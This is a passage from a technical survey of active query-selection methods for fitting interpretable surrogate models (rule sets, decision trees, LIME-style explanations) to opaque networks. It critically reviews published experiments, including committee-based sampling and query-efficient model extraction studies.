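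Suppose the bank has 1,000 labelled applications, and a rule covers a tenth of the input space but only 25 of those applications. The density inside the rule is a quarter of the average, so the bounds lie $2\beta$ from the estimate. Another 75 queries inside the rule raise the density to the average and halve that distance.

The algorithm compares two edits, the one with the best estimate and whichever other edit has the highest upper bound. While the first edit's lower bound is below the second's upper bound, the algorithm queries one new input inside each of the two edited rules and recalculates the estimates and bounds. It makes no queries for edits that have no chance of being chosen.

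To create a new input, the algorithm takes a record that doesn't satisfy the rule and changes only the features the rule tests. For the rule "income above 60,000", it might change an applicant's income from 35,000 to 72,000. It creates a pool of such inputs and queries the one whose nearest labelled neighbour inside the rule is farthest away. Lu and Ester had also tried uniformly random inputs, which worked poorly, and inputs drawn from an estimate of the data distribution, which improved the results only slightly.

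The distance between the bounds does not depend on how mixed the labels are. If the labelled inputs are equally dense, the bounds are equally far apart whether the network approves everyone a rule covers or only half of them. Because the algorithm measures density relative to volume, it can also query combinations of features that few real applicants have. It then estimates fidelity from the real and synthetic inputs together, without importance weights, and Lu and Ester acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

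In the census experiment described earlier, the control received the same number of extra inputs before the search began. It achieved about 85% of the gain in agreement and 88% of the gain in F1. The next table shows what else changed.

| Version | Recall | Precision | Rules | Conditions per rule | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra inputs | 0.602 | 0.809 | 29 | 2.4 | 70 |
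| Extra inputs added beforehand | 0.678 | 0.802 | 28 | 2.9 | 82 |
| Extra inputs queried during the search | 0.688 | 0.803 | 24 | 4.4 | 105 |

Most of the improvement was in recall, the share of the network's positive predictions that the rules also label positive. Lu and Ester describe the active version's output as simpler because it had the fewest rules of the three. But its rules were longer, so a reader would have to check more conditions in total than with either of the others.

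The precision and recall figures imply that the network predicts a high income for about 21% of the test records. An empty rule set, which predicts a low income for everyone, would therefore agree with the network about 79% of the time. The active version agrees 89.7% of the time, which is about 11 points higher than the empty rule set but only 0.2 points higher than the control. One data set isn't enough to tell whether such a small difference would recur.

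Lu and Ester also gave six other learning programs the same number of extra inputs in advance. Agreement rose by 1.4 points for another rule-set learner, by 0.8 for a neural network and by 0.1 to 0.3 for the rest. Lu and Ester take these small gains as evidence that queries should be made during learning. But none of the six programs had an active version for comparison. Some may also have had little to gain from any extra data, since there were already about 44,000 relabelled training records.

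### Fresh inputs at every node of a tree

The tree-growing algorithm of Bastani, Kim and Bastani, introduced earlier, also queries the network while it builds the surrogate. Their *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes the algorithm at greater length and tests it on more networks.

The algorithm first models the training inputs as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, with independent features within each component. For the bank, one component might describe salaried applicants and another the self-employed. When the tree needs a new test at a node, the algorithm draws inputs from the part of the mixture that reaches that node. If component $j$ makes up a share $\phi_j$ of the mixture and gives feature $i$ a value allowed at the node with probability $P_{ji}$, its share of the draws is proportional to $\phi_j\prod_i P_{ji}$. The product is the probability that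 an input from the component reaches the node.

For example, suppose 90% of applicants are salaried and 10% self-employed, and the node contains applicants earning over 100,000. If 2% of the salaried and 30% of the self-employed earn that much, 62.5% of the draws come from the self-employed component. The algorithm then draws each feature from a bell curve cut off at the node's limits, so every input lands inside the node.

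The next table gives the results for neural networks. The wine figures, already given, come from the shorter paper by Bastani and colleagues.

| Data | Measure | Fresh inputs at each node | Training-set baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine origin | F1 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Breast cancer | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | Squared error (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.59 |
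| Student grades | Squared error (lower is better) | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The fresh inputs helped every time, but the trees that used them were also trained on many more labels. In a test on diabetes records, where the opaque model was a random forest, the algorithm used 1,000 inputs per node. At that rate, a 31-node tree takes about 31,000 labels, while the data set had only 404 training patients.

The algorithm makes almost no use of uncertainty sampling. It draws inputs at random, and it draws as many at a node where the network approves everyone as at one where it approves half. It grows the tree where a split would best separate the classes, so mixed regions get more nodes and more labels, but it never compares possible queries to see which would be more useful.

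Bastani and colleagues tested whether covering the deeper nodes helps by comparing the newer algorithm with an older method, born-again trees, using the same Gaussian mixture for both. The born-again method draws from the whole mixture and discards inputs that don't reach the node. If only one input in 1,000 reaches it, keeping 1,000 takes about a million draws, so in practice the deep nodes receive few new examples. The newer algorithm gave higher fidelity at every tree size, both on the diabetes forest and on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart.

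The difference in stability was also large. Bastani and colleagues grew ten trees with each method and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same test. With a sample size of 2,000, the tests matched 52% of the time for their algorithm and 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000, they matched 67% and 25% of the time. The larger sample barely helped the born-again trees, which suggests that the location of the extra labels matters as well as their number. But an analyst who can make only a limited number of queries would gain less from Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, because the born-again method can discard inputs before querying the network.

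Bastani and colleagues prove that as the sample at each node grows, their tree converges to the one a greedy program would grow if it knew the network's output everywhere in the mixture. More queries therefore can't correct the greedy program's poor choice of root test or a mixture that describes real applicants badly. Some of the gains may also come from the source of inputs, since a similar bell-curve generator in PRELIM improved small trees without targeting any node.

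Lu and Ester tested the algorithm on the census data with a limit of 24 rules, the number their own method used. Its agreement with the network was 82.9%, four points above that of an empty rule set, and it found 22% of the network's positive predictions. They did not include an ordinary tree of the same size, so the low figure could be due to the tree's form and size rather than its queries.

In *Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models*, Saadallah and Morik (2020) also fit decision trees and use the opaque model's predictions to choose what to add to the training set in each round. They report that their method was robust on several real data sets compared with traditional ways of fitting surrogates. This result supports active sampling only to the extent that the traditional surrogates were fitted with as many labels.

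### Predicting where the surrogate is wrong

In the earlier five-tree example, all five trees gave confident but wrong predictions for candidate C, so their outputs could not reveal the error. *AID* (Hoang, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tries to find such inputs by learning where the surrogate and the network disagree.

The setting is a hospital that wants to imitate a disease-prediction network on a company's server while uploading as few patient records as possible. The surrogate is a logistic regression that uses at most 20 of 1,000 medical codes for each disease. It is only partly readable because a small neural network with a million weights adjusts the importance of the codes for each patient.

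The method works in rounds:

1. It fits the surrogate to the network's probabilities for the patients queried so far.
2. For each of those patients, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's, and marks the patient as a disagreement if the divergence exceeds a threshold.
3. It trains a separate classifier to predict these marks from the patient's record.
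4. It queries new patients for whom the classifier predicts disagreement.

In the five-tree example, the divergence between the trees' average and the network is 0.51 at candidate A, 0.10 at B and 0.48 at C (using natural logarithms). With a threshold of 0.4, A and C would both count as disagreements, whereas uncertainty sampling picks only A and a committee picks only B. But the analyst doesn't know C's divergence before querying it, and the classifier can predict that divergence only if the surrogate has made similar errors on patients it has already seen. The surrogate has also just been refitted to those patients, so its errors on them tend to be smaller than on new ones.

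Hoang and colleagues include a random baseline with the same budget of up to 5,000 queries. The network predicted death and ten diseases from 46,433 hospital records. Across the six outcomes they plot, the active version was more accurate than the random one, and its results varied less as the number of queries grew. This is one of the few direct tests of query choice with a neural network as the labelling oracle. But the plots measure accuracy against the patients' actual outcomes, so they don't show how much fidelity improved.

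The fidelity figures instead compare the method with other ways of explaining a network. On the hospital records, with 2,500 queries per method, its fidelity was 0.929, compared with 0.926 for the best rival, L2X. The standard deviations were 0.014 and 0.007, so the two were effectively tied. High fidelity was also easy to achieve on these data. L2X matched the network's verdicts in 93% of cases, even though it ranked a patient who had a condition above one who didn't only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

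With 500 queries on three artificial data sets, the method's lead over the best rival was larger, between 6 and 17 percentage points. The rivals mostly explain one prediction at a time and must reuse the nearest explanation for each new input, so much of the lead probably comes from using a single surrogate for the whole data set.

Hoang and colleagues also prove that their rule needs fewer labels than random sampling. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between the network's two class probabilities for any input. Their bound on the number of labels grows with $1/\gamma^4$ for random queries and with roughly $1/\gamma^2$ for queries in the region of disagreement. If the smallest gap is 0.02, as at candidate C, and the allowed chance of failure is 5%, the bound is about 11.5 million labels for random queries and can be as low as 4,600 for queries in the region of disagreement.

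Few surrogates meet the conditions of the proof. It assumes that the surrogate can fit the network almost perfectly, that the method samples from exactly the right region, and that this region never grows. A tree of depth 3 fails the first condition. If the network's probability changes smoothly with income, the gap is zero at the boundary, which makes both bounds infinite.

### Surrogates for a single prediction

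Sometimes the analyst wants to know only why the network declined one applicant. LIME, a widely used method, generates variations on the application, called perturbations, and gets the network's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to perturbations closer to the original application. The coefficients indicate how much each feature contributed. For images, the features are usually patches that LIME can show or hide.

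The query budget matters more here because each explanation needs its own surrogate. At 1,000 queries per applicant, explaining the decisions for 10,000 applicants takes 10 million queries. LIME also chooses its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed a Bayesian version, BayesLIME, which puts an error range around each coefficient. They use the same calculation to choose perturbations, and call this focused sampling. Let the rows of $Z$ be the $N$ perturbations queried so far, and let $W$ be a diagonal matrix of their closeness weights. The variance of the surrogate's prediction for a new perturbation $z$ is

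$$\mathrm{var}(z)=s^2\,(1+z^\top Vz)\,\frac{N}{N-2},\qquad V=(Z^\top WZ+I)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $s^2$ is, apart from a small penalty on large coefficients, the weighted average squared error so far. Focused sampling draws a pool of candidates and picks a batch at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{var}(z)/\tau)$. A small $\tau$ makes it strongly favour the candidates with the highest variance.

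Suppose an image has two patches. The analyst has queried the network eight times with only the left patch visible and once with only the right, each with weight 1. Then $z^\top Vz$ is $1/9$ for another query of the left patch and $1/2$ for another query of the right, so focused sampling favors the right.

That preference didn't depend on the network's outputs, because $V$ depends only on which perturbations the analyst queried. The outputs do affect $s^2$, but $s^2$ scales every candidate's variance equally, so it changes how strongly the method favours the top candidates without changing their order. Focused sampling therefore fills gaps in coverage, but it can't target queries at places where the linear model is wrong, as it would be if the network recognised a dog only when both patches were visible.

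Slack and colleagues compared focused with random sampling on 100 images of French bulldogs, using a large image-recognition network and 20 patches per image. BayesLIME's error estimate stabilized within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, but took over 1,000 with random sampling. However, the estimate for each method is computed from the perturbations that method used, so the two were not evaluated on the same perturbations.

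An independent check gave a smaller saving, of about a third. Slack and colleagues computed reference explanations for a neural network from 10,000 random perturbations, then added up the differences between the reference coefficients and those from each method at equal query budgets. Focused sampling reduced the total to 0.1 after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450. This also shows that focused sampling was approaching the same explanation as random sampling, rather than a biased one. However, the reference is itself a linear model, so matching it does not show how well any linear model can describe the network.

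BayesLIME's error ranges may save more queries than focused sampling does, because they show when to stop. Halving a coefficient's range takes about four times as many perturbations. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimated number needed for high certainty ranged from 200 to 20,000. An analyst who used the same number for every image would waste far more queries on the easy ones than focused sampling saves.

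Slack and colleagues also measured how much explanations changed when the input changed slightly. Across their data sets, BayesLIME and a similar method based on Shapley values were on average 53% more stable than the originals when using the same number of perturbations. Given the same perturbations and weights, BayesLIME's average coefficients are identical to LIME's, so the improvement probably comes from the choice of perturbations.

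### Keeping the queries close to the input

If the features are numbers rather than patches, $z^\top Vz$ is largest for extreme values, which tell the analyst little about the applicant in question. Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, counter this in a method called UnRAvEL by subtracting a penalty for distance. It replaces the linear model with a Gaussian process, a flexible way of fitting curves that also gives a standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$ at every point. To explain the prediction for $x_0$, it chooses the query

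$$x_n=\arg\max_x\left[-\left\lVert x-x_0-\frac{\bar\sigma\varepsilon}{\log n}\right\rVert_2+\sigma_n(x)\right],$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of the features and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first term pulls the query towards a random point near $x_0$, and the second pulls it towards places where the Gaussian process is unsure.

The random offset shrinks as the queries accumulate, from a typical size of about 0.43 feature standard deviations at the tenth query to 0.22 at the hundredth. The distance and uncertainty terms are also in different units. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 and the network outputs a probability, the penalty for moving one unit away from the random point is larger than what the uncertainty term is likely to add, so the distance term probably determines most of the queries.

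Saini and Prasad explained ten inputs from each of five data sets, running each method 50 times with 100 queries per run. They compared the five most important features from every pair of runs using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of all features on either list that appear on both. Lists that share four features have a distance of 0.33, and lists that share two have a distance of 0.75.

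| Task | LIME | UnRAvEL, linear version | UnRAvEL, flexible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.743 | 0.499 | 0.146 |
| Classification | 0.826 | 0.655 | 0.295 |
| Classification | 0.520 | 0.402 | 0.288 |
| Regression | 0.664 | 0.462 | 0.539 |
| Regression | 0.687 | 0.503 | 0.701 |

The linear version is the fairer comparison, since its surrogate has nearly the same form as LIME's, and it was more stable than LIME on all five data sets. But UnRAvEL's queries also stay much closer to the input. Runs that all query nearly the same points will produce similar explanations, whether or not those explanations match the network far enough from the input to be useful. A method that always used the same 100 perturbations would have a distance of zero between its explanations. A random baseline drawn from the same shrinking neighbourhood would show how much the uncertainty term contributes.

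The opaque models in these tests were support vector machines and ensembles of trees. For a neural network that classifies images, Saini and Prasad compared explanations by eye and judged UnRAvEL's after 100 queries to be consistent with LIME's after 10,000. This result is promising, but they did not quantify the consistency.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, criticise both earlier methods. BayesLIME ignores closeness when it scores candidates, and UnRAvEL can query points near the input again and again. Their own method, EAGLE, multiplies the uncertainty by the closeness weight $\pi(z)$ and queries the candidates with the highest

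$$\pi(z)\,z^\top Vz.$$

They derive the score from how much information a label is expected to give about the coefficients. If the noise level is known, adding one perturbation reduces the entropy of the coefficients by $\tfrac12\ln(1+\pi(z)\,z^\top Vz)$, which is largest when the score is largest. The score includes the weight $\pi(z)$ because the fit gives distant perturbations little weight, so their labels hardly change the coefficients.

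Suppose $z$ is the change in an applicant's income and the closeness weight is $\exp(-z^2/w^2)$. BayesLIME's variance grows with $z^2$, so BayesLIME favours the largest change in the pool. EAGLE's score is proportional to $z^2\exp(-z^2/w^2)$, which peaks at $z=\pm w$. If $w$ is 5,000, EAGLE queries versions of the applicant whose income is about 5,000 higher or lower. These changes are large enough to measure a slope but small enough to carry weight in the fit.

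EAGLE's score doesn't depend on the network's outputs either, so the analyst could plan every query in advance and send them in one large batch, which is useful when each call is slow. For the same reason, EAGLE, like BayesLIME, can't adjust its queries where the network's output bends.

Chugh and colleagues prove that with $d$ features, the scores of the first $t$ queries add up to at most $2d\ln(1+t/d)$. For 20 features, the limit is 72 after 100 queries and 157 after 1,000, so later queries add much less than early ones. The same limit holds for randomly chosen perturbations, so it doesn't show that EAGLE needs fewer queries than random sampling. In analyzing how many queries EAGLE needs, they also assume that the network is linear near the input, apart from random noise.

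In experiments on four tabular and two image datasets, Chugh and colleagues report that EAGLE gave more reproducible explanations than BayesLIME and three other methods. They also report higher information gain and a better-spread sample, but EAGLE can be expected to score well on both measures because they are calculated from $V$, the matrix its rule is designed to shrink.

### Choosing queries to measure fidelity

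Testing a local surrogate can take more queries than fitting it. Burger fitted each of his local surrogates to 3,000 perturbations and measured its fidelity on a separate 4,500. For 50 inputs, that comes to 150,000 queries for fitting and 225,000 for testing.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to reduce the cost of testing by using one language model to choose which examples to label when evaluating another. The choosing model sees a few labelled examples in its prompt, needs no further training, and can be much smaller than the model under test. Across four data sets and four versions of the target model, this method generally estimated the target's error better than testing on randomly chosen examples. It did badly in one case, a 70-billion-parameter model on a set of film reviews, because many of the labels were wrong.

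An analyst could estimate a loan tree's fidelity in the same way, using the network's decisions as the labels. Wrong labels would not be a problem, because fidelity is defined as agreement with the network. Suppose the tree's fidelity is 0.91, and a model that takes little compute can identify a fifth of the applications that contains four fifths of the disagreements between the tree and the network. If the analyst draws about 45% of the test queries from that fifth and weights the results to match the full population, 560 queries give as precise an estimate as 1,000 random ones.

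## Experiments that query where several surrogates disagree

Researchers have tested committees of interpretable models in cognitive science, symbolic regression and decision-tree learning, and committees of opaque models in chemistry and materials science. In the experiments below, the answers to queries came from simulated agents, known formulas, recorded labels and physics calculations rather than from a trained network, so the results apply to imitating a network only by analogy.

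### Designing experiments on simulated agents

Éltető and colleagues built ATLAS to produce a theory of how a person or animal learns from rewards, using as few experiments as possible. They tested it on two simulated agents whose rules they knew. In each experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and a table fixed in advance determines which options earn a reward on each trial. The simpler agent keeps an estimated value for each option, moves the chosen option's value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward (1 or 0), and usually picks the option with the higher value. The other agent also tracks its average recent reward and gradually forgets its preferences.

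In each round, ATLAS fits 128 small recurrent networks, with four random seeds at each of 32 levels of the complexity penalty. The penalty shuts off most of the connections inside a network, leaving few enough to draw as a small diagram of what influences what. ATLAS then picks a committee from the 128 networks, and the committees that Éltető and colleagues show have two members.

ATLAS scores a table of rewards by simulating each member's choices and comparing how probable they are under that member and under the other. Suppose that on one trial the first member picks the left option with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. The first member's choices have an average log-probability 0.37 higher under the first member than under the second. The second member's choices have an average log-probability 0.51 higher under the second member than under the first, so the trial adds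 the average of the two differences, 0.44, to the score. If both members pick left with probability 0.5, the trial adds nothing, even though their choices are unpredictable.

The random baseline filled each table by coin toss. A second baseline used rewards whose probabilities drift slowly, a common design in psychology. ATLAS recovered the correct diagram in all eight runs after 100 experiments for both agents. Random tables took 1,000 experiments to do as well. Drifting rewards also took 1,000 for the simpler agent, and never did as well for the other. Models fitted to 100 ATLAS experiments predicted choices in new experiments nearly as well as models fitted to 1,000 random ones. Éltető and colleagues estimate that ATLAS needs a fifth to a tenth as many experiments overall.

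The comparison is fair because the random tables came from the same set of possible tables and the same procedure fitted the final models. But the conditions favoured ATLAS. The small networks can reproduce either agent almost exactly, whereas a depth-3 tree cannot reproduce the bank's network. Éltető and colleagues cite studies in which random experiments beat actively chosen ones because the models were too restrictive. A large trained network also has no small diagram to recover, so only their measure of predictive accuracy would carry over directly.

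The procedure itself carries over. It needs an oracle that responds to made-up inputs, a set of surrogates that differ in complexity, and a way to search for inputs on which they disagree. The models in the committee don't have to be readable. When Éltető and colleagues chose experiments with ordinary opaque recurrent networks and fitted readable models only at the end, the only significant loss was a small one in prediction. An analyst could therefore choose queries with whatever models are quick to fit and still end up with a small tree. Speed matters because ATLAS took 30 to 60 minutes to design one experiment with about 130 parallel workers, and the bank's network could label millions of applications in that time.

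### Committees of formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Haut, Banzhaf and Punch (2023), in *Active Learning in Genetic Programming*, used a method that keeps a population of 300 formulas, alters and recombines them at random, and favours those that fit well and are short. The population provides a committee at little extra cost:

1. The program starts with three random labelled points and evolves a population of formulas.
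2. It sorts the labelled points into between three and ten clusters.
3. For each cluster, it picks the formula that fits those points best, skipping any formula it has already picked.
4. It searches for the input where the chosen formulas' predictions are most spread out, and asks for the correct value there.
5. It evolves the population again with the new point, and repeats until some formula fits perfectly.

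Formulas picked by cluster are accurate in different places, so their disagreements are less likely to come from formulas that are inaccurate everywhere.

The test problems came from a benchmark of 100 physics formulas. Haut and colleagues left out 37 that their program could solve from three points and 28 that generally took all of the 1,000 points they allowed, so the results cover the 35 of medium difficulty. They ran each method 100 times per formula and recorded the median number of points it needed. The table gives five of the 35, chosen to show the range of outcomes. The "farthest point" rule picks the input farthest from those already labelled, without using the formulas.

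| Formula | Uniform random | Bell-curve random | Farthest point | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 7 | 88.5 | 82 | 35.5 | 35 |
| No. 24 | 49 | 58 | 23 | 28 |
| No. 43 | 453 | 82 | 533.5 | 192.5 |
| No. 9 | 120.5 | 155.5 | 210.5 | 160 |
| No. 60 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The best version of the committee needed fewer points than uniform sampling on 25 of the 35 formulas, the same number on eight and more on two. The median reduction was only 10%, because many of the formulas need only about ten points anyway. On the 13 formulas for which uniform sampling took at least 30 points, the median reduction was 31%. The farthest-point rule reduced the number of points by 19% on the same 13, so spreading the points out is enough to get much of the benefit.

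Formula 43 shows how much the distribution used to draw random points can matter. Drawing them from a bell curve centred on the middle of the range took 82 points, fewer than half as many as the committee needed. The committee won against bell-curve sampling on 18 formulas, tied on 12 and lost on five.

These figures slightly overstate how well the committee performs, since they come from the best of six versions that Haut and colleagues tried on the same formulas. The versions that divided the spread of the predictions by their average size did little or no better than random sampling overall. That ratio becomes enormous where the average is close to zero, even if the formulas barely differ. On two further problems, a rule combining disagreement with distance needed 13 and 7 points, while uniform sampling needed 18 and 9.

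In every case, the oracle was a formula that the program could express. A fitted formula will almost never match a neural network exactly, so the loop would have no natural end, and the committee could keep disagreeing about details that no short formula can capture.

### Committees of near-optimal trees

The tree experiments come closer to the bank's problem because they include cases where no tree on the committee can be right. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick tested committees made up of all small trees with nearly the lowest loss, on five data sets. These committees beat random-forest committees by up to 20%, and on four of the five data sets the lead grew as labels accumulated. A lead that came only from better queries should eventually shrink, since every method ends up with labels for much the same records. The small-tree committees also made the final predictions, by majority vote, so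 part of the lead probably came from the difference between the two kinds of predictor.

They also compared keeping duplicate trees with removing them. Keeping the duplicates sometimes gave slightly better results, so the case for removing them is weaker in practice than in theory.

Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues removed the main confusion by using the committee only to choose queries and fitting a separate tree for predictions. They ran 25 repetitions on each of 20 data sets and counted the labels each method needed to reach 70%, 80% and 90% of the total gain in accuracy. The median for near-optimal committees was less than half the number random sampling needed. Random-forest committees and uncertainty sampling were less reliable, needing more than twice as many labels as random sampling on some data sets.

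Some of these savings came where there was little accuracy to gain. On seven of the 19 real data sets for which Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues give details, a tree fitted to every label was less than two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. On those seven, much of the growth in accuracy may be recovery from a poor tree fitted to the first 20 labels. The method is also slow. A full run on 10,459 credit records took 19 hours, compared with seven for random sampling.

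Weighting the trees seems to have made little difference. On one set of bank marketing records, the committee of 19,024 trees had an effective size of 19,023.9, so the weights were almost equal.

Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues also ran an artificial test that resembles fitting a small tree to a network. A label was positive when a weighted sum of 20 yes/no features exceeded a threshold. A tree can only approximate such a rule in steps, and the best tree of depth 5 or less matched about 85% of the labels. Every tree committee did worse than random sampling, although the near-optimal committees came closest to it. The researchers call the committee in this setting a collection of "equally misspecified experts".

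A likely reason is that steps can approximate a slope in many almost equally good ways. The near-optimal trees differ in where they put the steps, so the committee queries those places. The answers can't identify a correct tree, because none of the trees is correct. The queries also skew the sample used to fit the final tree, and the fitting program did not use importance weights. A neural network's boundary can also slope, so this one artificial test may be a better guide for the bank's analyst than the 20 real data sets.

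Committees of trees can also fail when a correct tree exists but labels are scarce. In another test, the label depended on whether an even number of three features were "yes", and the data included up to 26 irrelevant features. At first, all the tree committees did worse than random sampling, and the near-optimal ones did worse than the random forests. With 20 labels, an irrelevant yes/no feature has about a 4% chance of matching the labels or their opposites at least 75% of the time, so one of the 26 will typically look useful. None of the three real features looks useful by itself. The best-fitting trees therefore initially rely on features that match the labels by chance, and the committee's queries concern those features. The near-optimal committees later recovered and overtook the random forests.

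### Whether disagreement predicts error

Simple algebra shows which errors a committee can detect. For numerical outputs, the members' average squared error at an input $x$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(g_k(x)-f(x)\big)^2=\big(\bar g(x)-f(x)\big)^2+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(g_k(x)-\bar g(x)\big)^2.$$

The last term is the committee variance, which the analyst can compute without a query. The term before it is the squared error of the committee's average, which the analyst can compute only after querying the network. In the earlier example of five trees and three candidates, the average squared error was 0.28 at candidate B, of which 0.24 was variance, and 0.19 at candidate C, where the variance was zero.

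Disagreement therefore reveals only some of the surrogates' errors. If three trees approve an applicant and two decline, at least two of them must differ from the network. If all five approve, they may all be right or all be wrong. How well disagreement tracks error overall depends on how much of their error the surrogates share, which has to be measured experimentally.

Much of the evidence comes from models of interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. The oracle here is a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies and reports that committee disagreement tracked true error "only weakly and unreliably" in several recent comparisons.

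Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, compared random queries with those chosen by a three-member committee's disagreement. They used three sets of chemical reactions and added 150 structures per round. The table shows how much sooner than random sampling each rule reached the same error target, averaged over the three sets. The coverage rule picks structures unlike those already labelled, measuring similarity by the pretrained network's internal activations.

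| Error measure | Committee (energy) | Coverage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, root mean square | 5.1% sooner | 38.3% sooner |
| Energy, mean absolute | 13.3% later | 25.5% sooner |
| Forces, root mean square | 13.3% sooner | 24.8% sooner |
| Forces, mean absolute | 1.7% later | 5.0% sooner |

The committee did better on root mean square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, than on mean absolute error. It seems to have found some of the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones. Ordinary cases matter more for a surrogate that has to match as many decisions as possible.

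The way Varga-Umbrich and colleagues set up the committee may partly explain its poor performance. All three members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the labelled examples during training, so there was little to make their predictions differ. But committees whose members started from different random weights performed similarly, so the shared start can't be the whole explanation. The committee method also selected the 150 highest-scoring structures in each round without filtering out near-copies, which the coverage rule was designed to avoid. With only two runs per data set, the smaller differences could easily be noise.

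Chepkasov and colleagues also report that active learning often cut the number of quantum calculations tenfold for models of a single material. Disagreement can save labels even if it is only weakly linked to error, because it can find some of the cases with large errors while ranking the rest poorly. But they add that the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random or diverse sample, so some savings may reflect weak baselines.

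Querying by disagreement can also produce data that are less useful for other purposes. In *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives*, Espinosa Castañeda, Dale and colleagues (2026) used a committee of two opaque tree ensembles to pick materials from four databases of computed properties. When they chose materials by the committee's disagreement about one property, a model's error on that property, averaged over the whole course of labelling, was 6.6% lower than with random sampling. On two properties not used in the choice, it was 2.3% higher. With random noise added to the disagreement scores, the error was 7.8% lower on the chosen property and only 0.2% higher on the others. Similarly, queries the bank chooses to explain approvals might be a poor basis for a second tree that explains how the network sets interest rates.

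### When every member makes the same mistake

Suppose the bank's network declines everyone who reports an income above 300,000, perhaps because such figures were usually typing errors in its training data, and 1% of applicants report one. A random starting sample of 20 applications includes no such applicant 82% of the time. Every tree fitted to such a sample is likely to approve high earners, because approvals rise with income up to 300,000. The vote on these applicants is then unanimous, so there is no disagreement to prompt a query about them.

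If all 500 queries were drawn at random, they would include at least one applicant from this group more than 99% of the time. Reserving a tenth of the queries for random draws is a common precaution, but those 50 draws would include one only about 40% of the time. A coverage rule would probably do better, because applicants with very high incomes are far from the others.

But labels alone may not be enough. The group accounts for one percentage point of fidelity, and a depth-3 tree may gain more by using all seven of its tests elsewhere. If so, every good depth-3 tree approves the high earners even after the analyst has labelled hundreds of them, and the committee is again unanimous, this time because the trees are too small.

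Adding deeper trees to the committee can expose this kind of omission, since a deeper tree has room for a test on high incomes and will disagree with the small ones. Further queries at high incomes still won't correct the small tree, but they show the analyst where it is wrong, which is worth noting beside the tree. The only sure way to detect an error that every member shares is to compare the surrogates with the network. Methods for copying a network without data do this by searching for inputs on which the copy and the network disagree.

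### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether a committee would help the bank's analyst, because they changed several things at once or used an oracle the surrogate could match. A direct test would change only the selection rule and keep the same trained network, surrogate class, source of candidates and query budget.

The experiment would also take little compute. The experimenter could generate 100,000 realistic applications, have the network label them all once, and store the labels for every rule to use. Each label would stay hidden from a rule until that rule selected the application. The rules should include random sampling, uncertainty sampling, a bootstrap committee, a near-optimal committee and a coverage rule. For each rule, the same program should fit the final depth-3 tree, with and without importance weights, after perhaps 50, 200 and 1,000 queries.

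The experimenter should test all the trees on the same large set of fresh applications. If two trees disagree on 5% of applications and have similar fidelity, the standard error of the difference in fidelity is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 test applications and 0.2 with 10,000. The experimenter would also need to repeat the procedure from several dozen starting samples, because luck in the first 20 labels can matter more than the query rule used afterward.

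Repeating the test with trees of depth 5 and depth 10 would show whether committees start to help as the surrogate matches the network more closely. The artificial experiments of Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues suggest they would, but those experiments made the target harder while keeping the trees the same size.

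## Experiments on copying networks with few queries

Security research comes closer to such a direct test. Companies that sell access to a model by the query worry that a customer could copy it, so researchers measure how good a copy can be made with a given number of queries. The oracle in these experiments is a trained model.

These results have limited bearing on readable surrogates because the copy is usually another opaque model, which can follow the original much more closely than a small tree can, and because it is usually scored by accuracy on the true labels rather than fidelity to the original. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists 44 papers on copying image classifiers, of which only 18 report fidelity. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) adds that a copy's accuracy means little unless the paper also reports the original's.

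### When the copy can match the original

Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied kernel support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries. An earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues used many queries to find inputs near the original's boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead queried only the inputs for which their own partial copy's predictions were uncertain.

| Data | Queries, earlier method | Accuracy | Queries, uncertainty of the copy | Accuracy |
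|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Census income | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

They report using 5 to 224 times fewer queries, but the top figure comes from the census data alone. On the other three data sets the saving was between 5 and 11 times, and the copies were three or four points less accurate, so part of the saving may come from stopping sooner. Both methods choose their queries actively, so the figures show that scoring candidates with the surrogate takes fewer queries than scoring them with the original, but they don't compare active selection with random sampling.

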